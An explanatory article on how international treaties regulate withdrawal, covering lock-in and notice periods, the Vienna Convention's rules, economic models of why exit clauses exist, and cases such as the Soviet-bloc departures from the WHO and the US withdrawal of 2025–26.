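# Withdrawal clauses, notice periods and lock-in periods in international treaties

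## The parts of a treaty's exit rules

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state that has consented to a treaty and owes the duties in it is called a party. Treaties can outlast the governments that signed them by decades, so negotiators usually agree in advance on when a party may announce its departure, how long it must then wait, whether it must give reasons, and what it still owes after leaving. These exit rules tend to appear at the end of the text, among the "final clauses", near the provisions on signature and official languages. Some treaties have no exit rules. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) cites a study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 randomly selected agreements, 60 per cent of which had an exit clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements in the sample had one, compared with fewer than half of the security agreements.

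Lawyers call leaving a treaty "withdrawal" or "denunciation". The United Nations Office of Legal Affairs, in its *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003), treats the two as one legal concept, a step by which a single state ends its own obligations while the treaty continues for the others. The government typically sends a letter of two or three paragraphs naming the date on which it will cease to be a party. The letter goes to the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty and receives notices about it. No other state has to approve. Iceland, for example, denounced the international whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later (Helfer, *Exiting Treaties*, 2005).

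### Leaving a treaty, ending it, pausing it and breaking it

Termination ends the treaty itself for all its parties. In a treaty between two states, withdrawal by one has the same effect, because a treaty needs at least two parties. When there are more than two, the treaty stays in force among those that remain. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which supplies the general rules for making, interpreting and leaving treaties, this is true even if departures reduce the membership below the number that first brought the treaty into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Genocide Convention of 1948, for example, ends if denunciations leave fewer than sixteen parties.

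Suspension pauses obligations under a treaty while the states remain parties to it. Two neighbours with a fisheries treaty, for example, might suspend its quotas for a season after a stock collapses. When the suspension ends, both owe the same duties as before without having to rejoin. In the meantime, Article 72 of the Vienna Convention requires them to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's return to operation. Like withdrawal, suspension normally needs a basis in the treaty or the agreement of all the parties. However, a smaller group may suspend provisions among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit it and doing so does not harm the other parties or undermine the treaty's purpose.

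Withdrawal is ordinarily the leaving state's own choice, but the word can also mean expulsion. In the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund, reprinted in the United Nations' *Handbook of Final Clauses* (1951), "compulsory withdrawal" means that the other members vote to expel a member that persistently defaults on its obligations. A state that ceases to belong to the Fund for any reason also loses its membership of the World Bank three months later, unless members with three-quarters of the Bank's votes let it stay.

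Breach is a party's failure to do what the treaty requires. Suppose a treaty limits each member's navy to ten submarines. A state that secretly builds an eleventh while still a member has breached the treaty. If it instead gives notice and waits until the notice takes effect before building, it has withdrawn, and almost all the consequences are different.

Helfer distinguishes exit from breach. Exit is public by definition, whereas a state can often hide a breach. Exit is also lawful. Once a state has properly left, nobody can bring it before the treaty's own tribunal or impose the treaty's own sanctions on it for failing to perform afterwards, and the remaining parties gain no right to stop performing in return. They can deny it any membership benefits that can be withheld from outsiders, and they can apply pressure by other means. Different people may also make the two decisions. In the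 United States, Congress can put the country in breach by refusing to fund a programme that a treaty requires, while the conventional view, when Helfer wrote, was that the President could withdraw without Congress.

The effect of withdrawal on a state's reputation is harder to predict. Helfer expects a state that follows the exit procedure and explains its decision to lose little of its standing as a law-abiding country. But a state that leaves an entire organisation may do more lasting damage to its reputation than one that breaks a single rule and stays.

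A serious enough breach changes what the other parties may do. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention covers "material" breach, which means either violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit. In a two-party treaty the injured side may then terminate or suspend. In a larger one:

- the other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the offender alone or among all of them;
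- a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender;
- any other party may suspend its own performance, if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of all.

The submarine treaty is probably of that last kind. Each navy's restraint makes sense only while the others hold back.

### When a state may leave

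Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw from a treaty only by applying the treaty's own provisions or those of the Convention. Article 54 provides two ordinary routes. A state may withdraw in conformity with the treaty, which in practice means following its exit clause, or at any time with the consent of all the parties, after consultation with any states that have ratified the treaty but for which it is not yet in force.

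The parties to a treaty can override every other restriction on withdrawal if they all consent. They can waive a waiting period, shorten a notice period, or release a state from a treaty that has no exit clause. Unanimous consent is hard to get, however, because a single refusal prevents it, even in a treaty with 150 parties.

The Convention also allows withdrawal on a few narrow grounds. A state may withdraw if performance has become impossible because something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared, for example if a river that two states agreed to share runs dry. It may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use either ground if its own breach caused the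 impossibility or the change. A state that relies on one must tell the other parties its reasons and, except in special urgency, give them at least three months to object. If any of them objects, the parties must seek a settlement through negotiation, mediation or another peaceful means. Ordinary exit clauses are far easier to use, and most do not require a state to give reasons.

If a treaty requires a year's notice and a government announces that it is leaving tomorrow, the announcement has no legal effect. Helfer explains that the state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing. Its position may even be worse than before, because an unlawful repudiation counts as a material breach, which allows the other parties to suspend their duties towards the state while it still owes them its own. The exit rules cannot force a government to keep complying, but they determine whether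 the other parties may treat it as a former member or as a member in default.

Under Article 44, a state can also withdraw only from the whole treaty, not from individual articles, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. For example, a 1949 agreement provisionally put into effect three draft customs conventions on road travel and transport, and its parties could denounce one or two of them and stay in the rest.

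The Convention has been in force since 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations, whose Secretary-General is the depositary. It is less certain whether the same exit rules bind the many states outside the Convention as customary law (the unwritten law that arises from consistent state practice). The UN's 2003 handbook treats the basic rules on ending and suspending treaties as custom, but Helfer calls the status of the withdrawal rules an open question.

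### Kinds of exit clause

To see what exit clauses negotiators write, Helfer reviewed the drafting guides of the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. He found that the clauses tend to fall into six types, counting the absence of a clause as one.

The most permissive type of withdrawal clause lets a party give notice of denunciation at any time. The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child has such a clause, but withdrawal takes effect only one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice.

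Other treaties rule out denunciation for a fixed number of years, called a lock-in period. Two 1949 agreements in the United Nations handbook of 1951 start the count at different points. A convention against trafficking in persons had a lock-in of five years from the day the convention came into force. An agreement on the circulation of educational films and recordings had a lock-in of three years from the day the agreement came into force for the particular state. A state that joined in the treaty's seventh year could therefore give notice immediately under the trafficking convention, but had to wait three years under the film agreement.

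A party may denounce some treaties only at fixed intervals. The model clause in the ILO's *Content of final provisions* sets an initial period of ten years, followed by a one-year window in which any party may denounce the convention. A denunciation takes effect one year after the ILO registers it. A party that misses the window must wait for the end of another ten-year period. If such a convention came into force on 1 January 2030, the first window would cover the whole of 2040. A government that decided only on 1 January 2041 to leave could not give notice until 1 January 2050 and would leave in 2051. A party could denounce the ILO's oldest conventions, from 1919 to 1927, at any time after the initial period. The organisation's conference introduced the windows in 1928 because it thought that this freedom made the whole system of mutual obligations precarious.

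A rarer type permits denunciation only during a specified period or when a specified event occurs. A fisheries treaty might, for example, let a party leave only in the six months after the members change the catch limits. The "supreme interests" clause of arms control treaties is similar because it ties exit to extraordinary events, but the departing state itself judges whether those events have happened.

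Exit can also be automatic. When the ILO revises a convention, a state that ratifies the new version may denounce the old one by doing so, without sending a separate letter. The ILO distinguishes these cases from "pure" denunciations, in which a state sets out to leave. Anyone counting departures has to do the same, because a state that replaces an old labour standard with a newer one hasn't really withdrawn.

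Treaties of the last type, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, have no provision on withdrawal. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that no party may withdraw unilaterally from such a treaty, with two exceptions.

### The exit timeline

For the clauses that set dates, three quantities matter. The lock-in period is the time in which a state may not yet give notice. The notice period is the time between the notice and the day it takes effect, and throughout it the state remains a full party with all its duties. A survival clause, where the treaty has one, keeps certain obligations alive for a further period after the state has left. They combine as follows:

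*Exit date = the later of (the day the state wants to give notice, the end of the lock-in) + the notice period*

*End of surviving obligations = exit date + the survival period*

Suppose a hypothetical treaty has a three-year lock-in, a one-year notice period and a five-year survival clause, and enters into force for a state on 1 January 2030. On 1 July 2031, a new government takes office and decides to leave. It cannot give notice until the lock-in ends on 1 January 2033. The notice takes effect on 1 January 2034, and the surviving obligations end on 1 January 2039. The state therefore leaves two and a half years after the decision, and its last obligations end seven and a half years after it. If the government had taken office in July 2036 instead, the lock-in would already have ended, so the state could have left in July 2037 and its last obligations would have ended in July 2042.

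The notice period normally starts when the depositary receives the letter, whatever date the letter bears. In a treaty with exit windows, the opening of the next window replaces the end of the lock-in as the relevant date. A survival clause usually keeps only some of a state's duties in force after it leaves. It adds to the default rule in Article 70, under which leaving does not cancel what a state already owed.

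The table applies the first line of the formula to clauses from the two United Nations handbooks, assuming the state wants to leave as early as possible.

| Treaty | Lock-in | Notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine convention (1997) | none | six months | six months after joining, or the end of any armed conflict the state is then fighting |
| Convention on Road Traffic (1949) | none | one year | one year after joining |
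| Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance (1947) | none | two years | two years after joining |
| Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants (2001) | three years from the state's own start | one year | four years after the state's start |
| Ozone layer convention (1985) | four years from the state's own start | one year | five years after the state's start |
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | twenty years from the treaty's start | one year | twenty-one years after the treaty's start |

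The last row depends on how the exit clause is read. The Stockholm Convention clearly bars a party from giving notice during the lock-in, so the two periods add up. The North Atlantic Treaty says that after twenty years, a party may cease to be a party one year after its notice. A lawyer could argue that notice given in year nineteen would have allowed exit at year twenty. The difference has not mattered since the twenty years ended in 1969, but in a treaty with a short lock-in and a long notice period, the same loose wording could cut the minimum stay by almost half.

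## Why states write a right to leave

Most treaty negotiators write down how states can leave, even though they presumably want the treaty to last. Helfer's explanation is that governments don't know when they sign whether a treaty will be far more burdensome in twenty years than it is today. An exit clause limits the damage by giving a disappointed party an easy, lawful way out. Other things being equal, he expects more states to ratify a treaty with such a clause. They may also promise more. A government that would never agree to halve its fishing fleet permanently might agree to halve it if it could reconsider later.

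Once the treaty is in force, the same clause causes trouble because parties may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes expensive or unpopular. The possibility of withdrawal also affects parties that want to stay. Suppose two states agree to share electricity, and one of them has to build a costly power line to the border. If its neighbour can leave at short notice, the state building the line will probably choose a smaller one, or not build it at all.

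John Setear, a legal scholar whom Helfer discusses, came close to recommending a ban on exit in a study of the ozone treaties, arguing that it obliges the parties to cooperate indefinitely. Helfer objects that a ban makes sense only after every affected state has joined, because before then it may keep states from ratifying. Strict limits on exit can also fail later, because a party that faces an unexpected rise in costs and cannot leave lawfully may break the rules.

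Helfer argues that how strict the limits on withdrawal should be depends on the number of parties, their relative power and the problem they want to solve. He doubts that negotiators can set the limits exactly right. Few treaties outside trade can credibly threaten a departing state with fines, so most have to rely on its fear of losing its reputation or the benefits of membership. These arguments are about incentives, and they don't measure how many more states would join a treaty if it were easier to leave.

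### Protection against being outvoted

In Helfer's account, governments worry about an uncertain future. They may also have reason to worry about how other members will vote. Many treaties create an organisation that goes on making decisions, so a state that joins accepts both the current policies and whatever the members vote for later. *Insuring the weak*, a working paper by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, argues that states which expect to lose those votes demand an exit right as insurance.

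The model has two blocs, a core and a weak bloc. The core has enough votes to pass what it wants, unless the rules require unanimity. The weak bloc does not, either because its members have few votes or because they want different things from everyone else. A rich country can be "weak" in this sense, for example when it pays most of an organisation's budget but a poorer majority decides how to spend it.

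If the organisation never forms, each bloc's payoff is 0. The initial policies are worth θ_C to the core and θ_W to the weak bloc, and both numbers are positive. After the founding, the core can propose a measure that is worth an extra *x* to itself and costs the weak bloc the same amount. If the measure passes, the payoffs are:

*Core: θ_C + x*

*Weak bloc: θ_W − x*

The core proposes the largest *x* that the weak bloc will tolerate. Suppose θ_C = 4, θ_W = 3, and the core would like *x* = 5.

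If the weak bloc has neither a veto nor an exit right, it can only accept the measure or walk out unlawfully. If it walks out, it loses the benefits of membership plus a further amount *w*, which covers legal disputes, practical adjustment and lost reputation. If *w* is 2, the weak bloc gets −2 whether it accepts (3 − 5) or walks out. Daßler and colleagues assume that a bloc accepts when the two payoffs are equal, so the measure passes. The core could not have taken more, since at *x* = 6 the weak bloc would have left.

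With a free exit right, the weak bloc can return to 0 at any time. It would leave rather than accept −2, so the core has to stop at *x* = 3, which is θ_W. With a veto, the weak bloc blocks every such measure, so *x* is 0.

| Rules | Measure passed (*x*) | Core's payoff | Weak bloc's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto, no exit right | 5 | 9 | −2 |
| Exit right | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 | 4 | 3 |

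The weak bloc can work all this out before it signs. Without an exit right or a veto it would end up at −2, and by staying out it gets 0, so it refuses to join. The core then gets 0 as well, instead of the 9 it hoped for. It does better to offer an exit right, which brings it 7, than a veto, which brings it 4. (If the weak bloc could dictate the terms, it would ask for the veto.)

In this example, the core asks for less because it knows that the weak bloc can leave. The exit right therefore works even though no state uses it, and Daßler and colleagues warn against concluding that an unused clause has no effect.

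The 0 in the table means that the weak bloc is no better off inside the organisation than outside it, and it joins only because the model assumes that indifferent blocs join. If lawful exit reduced a bloc's payoff by even 0.5, the core could raise *x* to 3.5, and the weak bloc would expect −0.5 and stay out. Exit probably does carry some penalty. Averell Schmidt finds that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. Daßler and colleagues argue that norms and imperfect information usually stop a core from taking everything it could. That seems right, but it means that an exit right persuades weak states to join only if the core also shows some restraint.

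The model also covers treaties that a state can profit from leaving, because it becomes free to do what the others still refrain from doing. Daßler and colleagues call this gain γ (gamma), which was 0 in the example, and assume that the core loses the same amount. If γ is 2, a weak bloc that leaves unlawfully ends up with −2 + 2 = 0, so the core cannot push it below 0. The weak bloc will therefore join even without an exit clause, and the core has no reason to offer one. The model thus predicts that exit clauses will be missing from the treaties that states gain most from leaving.

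### What founders actually wrote

Daßler and colleagues checked the founding documents of 264 international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 for exit clauses. They found one in 39 of the 94 organisations (41 per cent) that decide by unanimity, 70 of the 122 (57 per cent) where each state has one vote and a majority decides, and 37 of the 48 (77 per cent) where some states have more votes than others, as in the International Monetary Fund.

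The gap remains in a regression that controls for the organisation's size and subject, the inequality of power among its founders, and whether it predates the Vienna Convention. The average predicted chance of an exit clause is about 70 per cent without unanimity and 40 per cent with it. This regression covers only the 171 organisations with complete data.

These results fit the insurance argument better than a general fear of the future. States that fear a shock to themselves alone should want an exit clause under any voting rule. States that fear a shock to everyone should want majority voting, so that the organisation can respond, and should need an exit mainly where one member could block the response. Neither fear explains why exit clauses are more common where decisions do not require unanimity. But founders negotiate the voting and exit rules together, and Daßler and colleagues do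 not claim that one causes the other. There are also many exceptions. The World Health Organization decides by majority and its constitution has no exit clause, while OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, requires unanimity and has an exit clause.

The prediction about temptation had less support. Daßler and colleagues used enforcement powers as a stand-in for a strong temptation to defect, and found that whether an organisation had them made no measurable difference to whether it had an exit clause. The measure may be too crude, since it counts whether a clause exists and ignores what it says. At the International Criminal Court, for example, a state that loses a vote on certain amendments may leave at once, which is the kind of insurance the model describes. But ordinary withdrawal takes a year and does not stop cases already under way, so a government cannot use it to protect an official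 whom the court is already prosecuting.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) published a revised version, also called *Insuring the Weak*, in *International Studies Quarterly*. It covers organisations created up to 2005 and treats vetoes and exit rights as substitutes, either of which can protect a weak state. There is also some direct evidence of motive. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler and colleagues, quotes an adviser to the US State Department on the founding of the International Monetary Fund in 1944. The adviser wrote that small nations could withdraw if the others neglected their interests, and that the larger powers knew this, which "acts as a brake" on how they use their votes.

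### Paying to suspend and paying to leave

Leaving a treaty is a drastic response to a difficulty that may pass in a year or two. An escape clause lets a party suspend a particular promise instead. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) ask when governments would want such a clause and how large the penalty for using it should be.

In their model, two countries have agreed to keep tariffs low. In each period, unpredictable pressure from domestic firms determines how much a government would gain by raising them. The government can keep its promise, use the escape clause and pay a penalty *k*, or cheat, which ends cooperation for good. The highest penalty a government would pay to preserve the agreement is *K*.

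Suppose *K* is 6, and that over three years the gain from raising tariffs is 2, then 5, then 9. With a penalty of 1, the government escapes in all three years and the treaty achieves little. With a penalty of 4, it complies in the first year, escapes in the other two and can return to low tariffs afterwards. With a penalty of 8, it complies for two years, but in the third both the penalty and the gain from cheating exceed *K*, so it cheats and the agreement collapses. A moderate penalty therefore works best. Nobody has to enforce the penalty, because a government that wants to preserve the agreement bears it voluntarily, as long as the others can see that it has done so.

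Rosendorff and Milner find support for their model in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. A country that used its main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation, and governments used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules against "dumping" (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which did not require compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. Negotiators later made the escape clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. The comparison is imperfect because the escape clause also required stricter proof of injury, but the difference is in the direction the model predicts.

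Arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, allowed withdrawal but not temporary suspension. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands over weapons than over imports. Another reason may be that suspending an arms control treaty is harder to reverse than imposing a temporary tariff, because a country would keep what it learned from two years of missile tests.

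A treaty can also attach a penalty to leaving permanently. *I am leaving EU* (Huysmans 2016), a paper written with Christophe Crombez and later published in *Constitutional Political Economy*, applies this idea to currency unions and federations. In its model, two members each start with a positive benefit from the union, which then rises or falls at random. A member may stay through a bad period in the hope that it passes, but will want to leave if the benefit falls far enough.

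Suppose membership costs one member 4 a year and is worth 6 a year to the other. If exit is free, the first member leaves, and the two together are worse off by 2. If leaving means paying the second member 6 a year, the first stays. If its loss from membership grows to 8, it pays the 6 and leaves, which is better for the two together. The ideal penalty therefore changes with what the remaining member would lose at the time. Huysmans argues that even a fixed penalty can help if the alternative is a violent secession.

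The historical example is the Latin Monetary Union, a currency union that Belgium, France, Italy and Switzerland formed in 1865. Silver later lost much of its value against gold, and an 1885 clause required any departing state to buy back its silver from the other members' banks. No member left until Switzerland in 1926. Huysmans says the clause is "perhaps" why the union lasted, but one case is limited evidence.

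### Shocks and public goods

Daßler and colleagues do not include outside shocks in their model. If a shock cut the value of membership to the weak bloc from 3 to −1, the bloc would leave even if the core proposed nothing harmful. The core could keep it only by offering compensation, which the model does not allow. Shocks also give powerful states a reason to want an exit, since a defence organisation, for instance, is worth less to all its members when the world grows more peaceful. Huysmans includes shocks but assumes that members cannot renegotiate the terms of the union. In practice, according to a policy brief from the United Nations University, states often leave an organisation because they have failed to change it from inside.

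A bigger gap concerns what a state loses by leaving. In the worked example, a departing bloc gives up everything the organisation provided. Helfer points out that this is roughly true of a trade agreement, because the members can withhold low tariffs from a country that leaves. Negotiators can give such a treaty a generous exit clause at little risk. But it is not true of a treaty that supplies a public good, a benefit that nobody can be shut out of, such as a stable climate. A state that leaves still benefits from the others' efforts and no longer has to contribute. If the weak bloc could keep 2 of its 3 units of benefit after leaving, it would reject any measure that cost it more than 1. The remaining members, meanwhile, would get less of the public good or contribute more to it. The model accounts for this only through γ, the gain from defecting.

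The founders of the International Monetary Fund included an exit clause, which Poland, Cuba and Indonesia all used between 1950 and 1965. Daßler and colleagues regard global financial stability as a public good that every departure weakens. In their account, the founders accepted a clause that worked against the Fund's purpose because they needed weak states to join.

Helfer describes other ways to protect a public good. Negotiators can provide that a treaty enters into force only when enough states have ratified it, or that it ends if too many leave, so that no state is left to provide the good alone. A small group can require every member to ratify before the treaty takes effect and allow no exit afterwards. The five states around the Caspian Sea did this in their 2003 convention on its marine environment. An early draft allowed denunciation, but the drafters removed the clause so that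 none of the five, all of which had helped to pollute the sea, could withdraw on its own. The same approach would be risky with 150 states, since any one of them could keep the treaty from entering into force.

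## Treaties that say nothing about leaving

The five Caspian states deliberately left an exit clause out of their convention. With other treaties, it can be hard to tell whether the negotiators wanted to prevent withdrawal, failed to agree about it, or assumed that any state could leave anyway. The United Nations Charter, the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations have no provision on withdrawal, denunciation or termination. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the rule for such treaties.

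### What Article 56 provides

The article applies only if a treaty has no provision on its termination and does not provide for withdrawal. A fixed term counts as a provision on termination, so the article does not cover a ten-year treaty with no exit clause. Sir Humphrey Waldock drafted a version of the rule in 1963 for the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts. He reasoned that parties who set a fixed term have already ruled out leaving before it ends.

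The presumption that no party may withdraw on its own has two exceptions. A state may leave if it can establish that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. If there is doubt, the state stays bound.

Suppose three states sign a treaty of alliance with no final clauses. If the minutes of the negotiations record that any of them could leave once the war was over, a departing state can cite the minutes as evidence that the parties intended to allow withdrawal. Without minutes, it can still argue that an alliance is by nature temporary. If the treaty instead fixed the border between the three states, a departing state would have difficulty making either argument.

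A state that qualifies under either exception must still give at least twelve months' notice. Waldock considered requiring only "reasonable" notice, but he preferred a definite period because the rule was meant to settle what the parties had left open. Some treaties, mostly those that renew automatically every few years, require only six months. The Commission kept the longer period to protect the other parties.

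States have not always respected the notice requirement in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention. Helfer cites the United States' withdrawal from a protocol that gave the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, jurisdiction over consular disputes. The American letter mentioned no notice period and apparently claimed immediate effect. The United States is not a party to the Convention, so Article 56 binds it only if the rule is also customary law. Mark Villiger, whom Helfer cites, doubts that the rule was customary law when states adopted the Convention but argues that it has become so since.

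### From two drafts to one article

In 1871 the European powers declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. They were responding to Russia, which had renounced part of the peace settlement that ended the Crimean War. Many lawyers came to treat the declaration as the general rule for treaties without a withdrawal clause.

Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who drafted for the Commission before Waldock, largely agreed. In his 1957 report, he assumed that a silent treaty lasts indefinitely and ends only by mutual agreement. He allowed exceptions for treaties whose terms implied a right to leave, and for a few classes, such as alliances and commercial agreements, whose nature required such a right.

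Waldock doubted that such a general presumption still existed. The 1871 declaration concerned a peace settlement, which states normally intend to be permanent. By the 1960s, most treaties on trade or technical matters had exit clauses. When such a treaty lacked one, he thought, the parties had probably still meant it to be terminable. He also denied that this view weakened the principle that states must keep their treaties, because a state that left on notice was keeping the agreement if the parties had tacitly agreed that each could do so.

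Lawyers on the other side drew the opposite conclusion from the same practice. They argued that states knew how to write an exit clause, so when they left one out they must have meant to exclude withdrawal. Both inferences are reasonable, and which is right depends on why the particular treaty lacks the clause.

Waldock's solution was to sort treaties by subject.

| A party could leave | A party could not leave |
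|---|---|
| Trade treaties | Treaties that fix boundaries or transfer territory |
| Alliances and military cooperation | Special regimes for an area, river, waterway or airspace |
| Technical cooperation, for example in science or culture | Treaties of peace and disarmament |
| Treaties on arbitration, conciliation or judicial settlement | Final settlements of a dispute |
| Constitutions of international organisations | General treaties that codify or develop international law |

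Humphrey Waldock's 1963 draft on the law of treaties presumed that parties could withdraw from some kinds of treaty that had no exit clause. He reluctantly included arbitration treaties among them. A United Nations survey had collected more than 200 treaties on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and nearly all of them either ran for a fixed term or allowed termination on notice. Members could also leave an international organisation, with a notice period set by the organisation, unless its established practice ruled out withdrawal. Waldock presumed that parties could not withdraw from disarmament or peace treaties. The main nuclear treaties since then have had exit clauses, so this presumption doesn't apply to them.

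For treaties on neither list, Waldock applied the traditional presumption against withdrawal, "more from respect for the authorities than from any deep conviction". He told the International Law Commission in debate that he might have gone "rather far" in admitting implied rights to leave, and that the practice he had studied had led him to conclusions he had not expected.

The International Law Commission dropped both lists from its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, completed in 1966. Under the draft, a state could withdraw from a treaty that said nothing about leaving only if it was proved that the parties had intended to allow withdrawal. Some members wanted an implied right to leave alliances. The majority answered that intention was a question of fact, and that the character of a treaty was only one piece of evidence about it.

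Governments reopened the question at the Vienna conference two years later. According to the United Nations' *59th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968), the British delegate, Sir Francis Vallat, proposed making the character of a treaty a separate ground for leaving it. Cyprus supported him, arguing that an alliance could not sensibly bind its members for ever once the reason for it had gone. Italy replied that a state wishing to keep the right to leave could always ask for a clause. Spain, Colombia and Venezuela wanted to reverse the presumption, so that parties could leave a treaty with no withdrawal clause unless its nature or the circumstances in which it was concluded indicated otherwise.

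The final article keeps the Commission's presumption against a right to withdraw, but adds the exception Britain proposed for treaties whose character implies such a right. The final text says "nature" instead of "character". Helfer calls the article an uneasy compromise. It omits Waldock's lists of treaty types, so lawyers have to argue in each dispute about which kinds of treaty imply a right to leave.

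### States that tried to leave

The United Nations Charter has no exit clause partly because Germany, Italy and Japan had all used their right to leave its predecessor, the League of Nations, in the years before the Second World War. Nevertheless, the conference that adopted the Charter in 1945 left unusually direct evidence of what the parties intended on withdrawal. It declared that the organisation did not aim to compel a member to go on cooperating if that member felt forced to leave by "exceptional circumstances".

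In January 1965 Indonesia announced that it was leaving the United Nations in protest at Malaysia's election to the Security Council, but it resumed its seat the following year. According to Helfer, states that left organisations without an exit clause soon came back, accepted that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of the dues for the time they had missed. Indonesia also accepted that it had only paused its participation, so nobody had to decide whether the 1945 declaration would have allowed it to leave permanently.

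The founders of the WHO omitted an exit clause because disease crosses borders and they wanted every country to be a member. The only ground for leaving that they recorded was a change to the constitution that a member had opposed and could not accept. Seven Soviet-bloc states announced their departure in 1949 and 1950 anyway, and several others followed later. A few claimed a legal right to leave, while most declared that they no longer considered themselves members, according to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*. The WHO refused to accept the withdrawals and classed the states as "inactive members". When they returned a few years later, they paid a fraction of their arrears and did not have to join again.

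Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland also left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, in the 1950s and later returned. Helfer interprets the Soviet bloc's departures as a way to pressure the organisations, and doubts that the bloc's governments meant to stay out permanently. The Soviet delegate at the 1968 Vienna conference supported the presumption against exit.

In 1971 Senegal denounced two of the four law of the sea conventions adopted in Geneva in 1958, one on territorial waters and one on fishing. Its president argued that the treaties benefited rich countries with well-equipped fleets, while poorer countries could only watch as others overfished the waters near their coasts. The United Kingdom objected that the conventions were "not susceptible to unilateral denunciation".

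The negotiating record partly supported the British. The Geneva conference had voted 32 to 12, with 23 abstentions, against an exit clause for the conventions that codified existing law. It also voted 25 to 6 against one for the fishing convention, which made new law. But 35 delegations abstained from that second vote, and some delegates had said during the discussions that states could leave under customary law anyway. A delegate who believed that could have voted against the clause as unnecessary. The record therefore shows that the conference refused to include an exit clause, but not necessarily that it agreed nobody could leave. The 1982 convention that largely replaced the Geneva treaties, and which Senegal later joined, does have an exit clause.

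The clearest ruling on a silent treaty came after North Korea tried in 1997 to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the covenant, responded with a formal interpretation, General Comment 26, which concluded that states cannot withdraw. The Committee found evidence of the parties' intention in an optional protocol negotiated at the same time. The protocol did provide for withdrawal, so the drafters had evidently not forgotten the subject. The Committee also considered the nature of the treaty. It reasoned that the rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them when the government changes, so the covenant is not temporary in the way that treaties states may leave normally are.

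The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, also rejected the denunciation but did not rely on Article 56. In his view, Article 54 allowed North Korea to leave only if every other party consented. Denmark replied that it did not consent, which was enough to prevent the withdrawal. The two approaches could lead to different results if all the parties agreed to release a state. The Secretary-General's reasoning would allow the state to leave. But if the rights belong to the population, as the Committee argued, governments may not be able to give them away even by unanimous consent, although the Vienna Convention makes no such exception.

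North Korea submitted a long-overdue report to the Committee in 2000 and took part in its examination the next year. This suggests North Korea accepted that it was still a party, though a government can file a report without respecting the rights in the treaty. Most commentators have since extended the Committee's reasoning to other human rights treaties without an exit clause, such as the 1979 convention on discrimination against women.

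One can take these episodes as proof that the law barred exit and that most of the states concerned eventually accepted this. The organisations did not treat the memberships as ended. The states that returned did not apply for readmission and paid something for years when they had not taken part, and North Korea resumed reporting.

But the same facts may show that barring exit does not work. The WHO could not make the Soviet-bloc states attend or pay. They stayed away as long as they liked and then settled for a fraction of what they owed. The part-payments don't help much in choosing between the two interpretations, because a state that had really left would have owed nothing for the years after its exit, and one that was still a member would have owed the full amount.

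The rule seems to have stopped none of these governments from leaving, but it seems to have made their return simpler. It is harder to know whether the rule deterred other states, because these cases would not include a government that considered leaving a treaty with no withdrawal clause and decided against it.

### The United States and the World Health Organization

When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress was uneasy that the organization's constitution had no exit clause, so it reserved a right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that the country met its financial obligations "in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly, in which all members vote, accepted this unanimously, and no other member has such a right.

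President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO in 2020, but the Biden administration cancelled it before the one-year notice period ended. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The United States notified the UN Secretary-General two days later and stopped paying its dues. On 22 January 2026, the administration announced that the withdrawal was complete, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) reports that the United States owed more than $130 million. Other estimates are about twice as high, including the $260 million for 2024 and 2025 in Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*.

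The United States gave the full year's notice, so the dispute is about payment. The country is still a member if payment is a condition of leaving, but if payment is a separate debt, it has left and owes the money as a former member. In a January 2026 report, the WHO's Director-General put this question to the governments and also asked whether the "current fiscal year" was the year of the notice or the year the notice took effect.

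Just Security argues that payment is a condition of withdrawal and that the United States has not legally left the WHO. It cites a 1947 Senate hearing at which the chair of the foreign relations committee said that withdrawal included an obligation to pay for the current year, so that the country would not abruptly upset the WHO's finances. That purpose fits better with payment before exit. But the senator's words would also describe a debt due afterwards, and the 1948 text does not specify what happens if the money never arrives.

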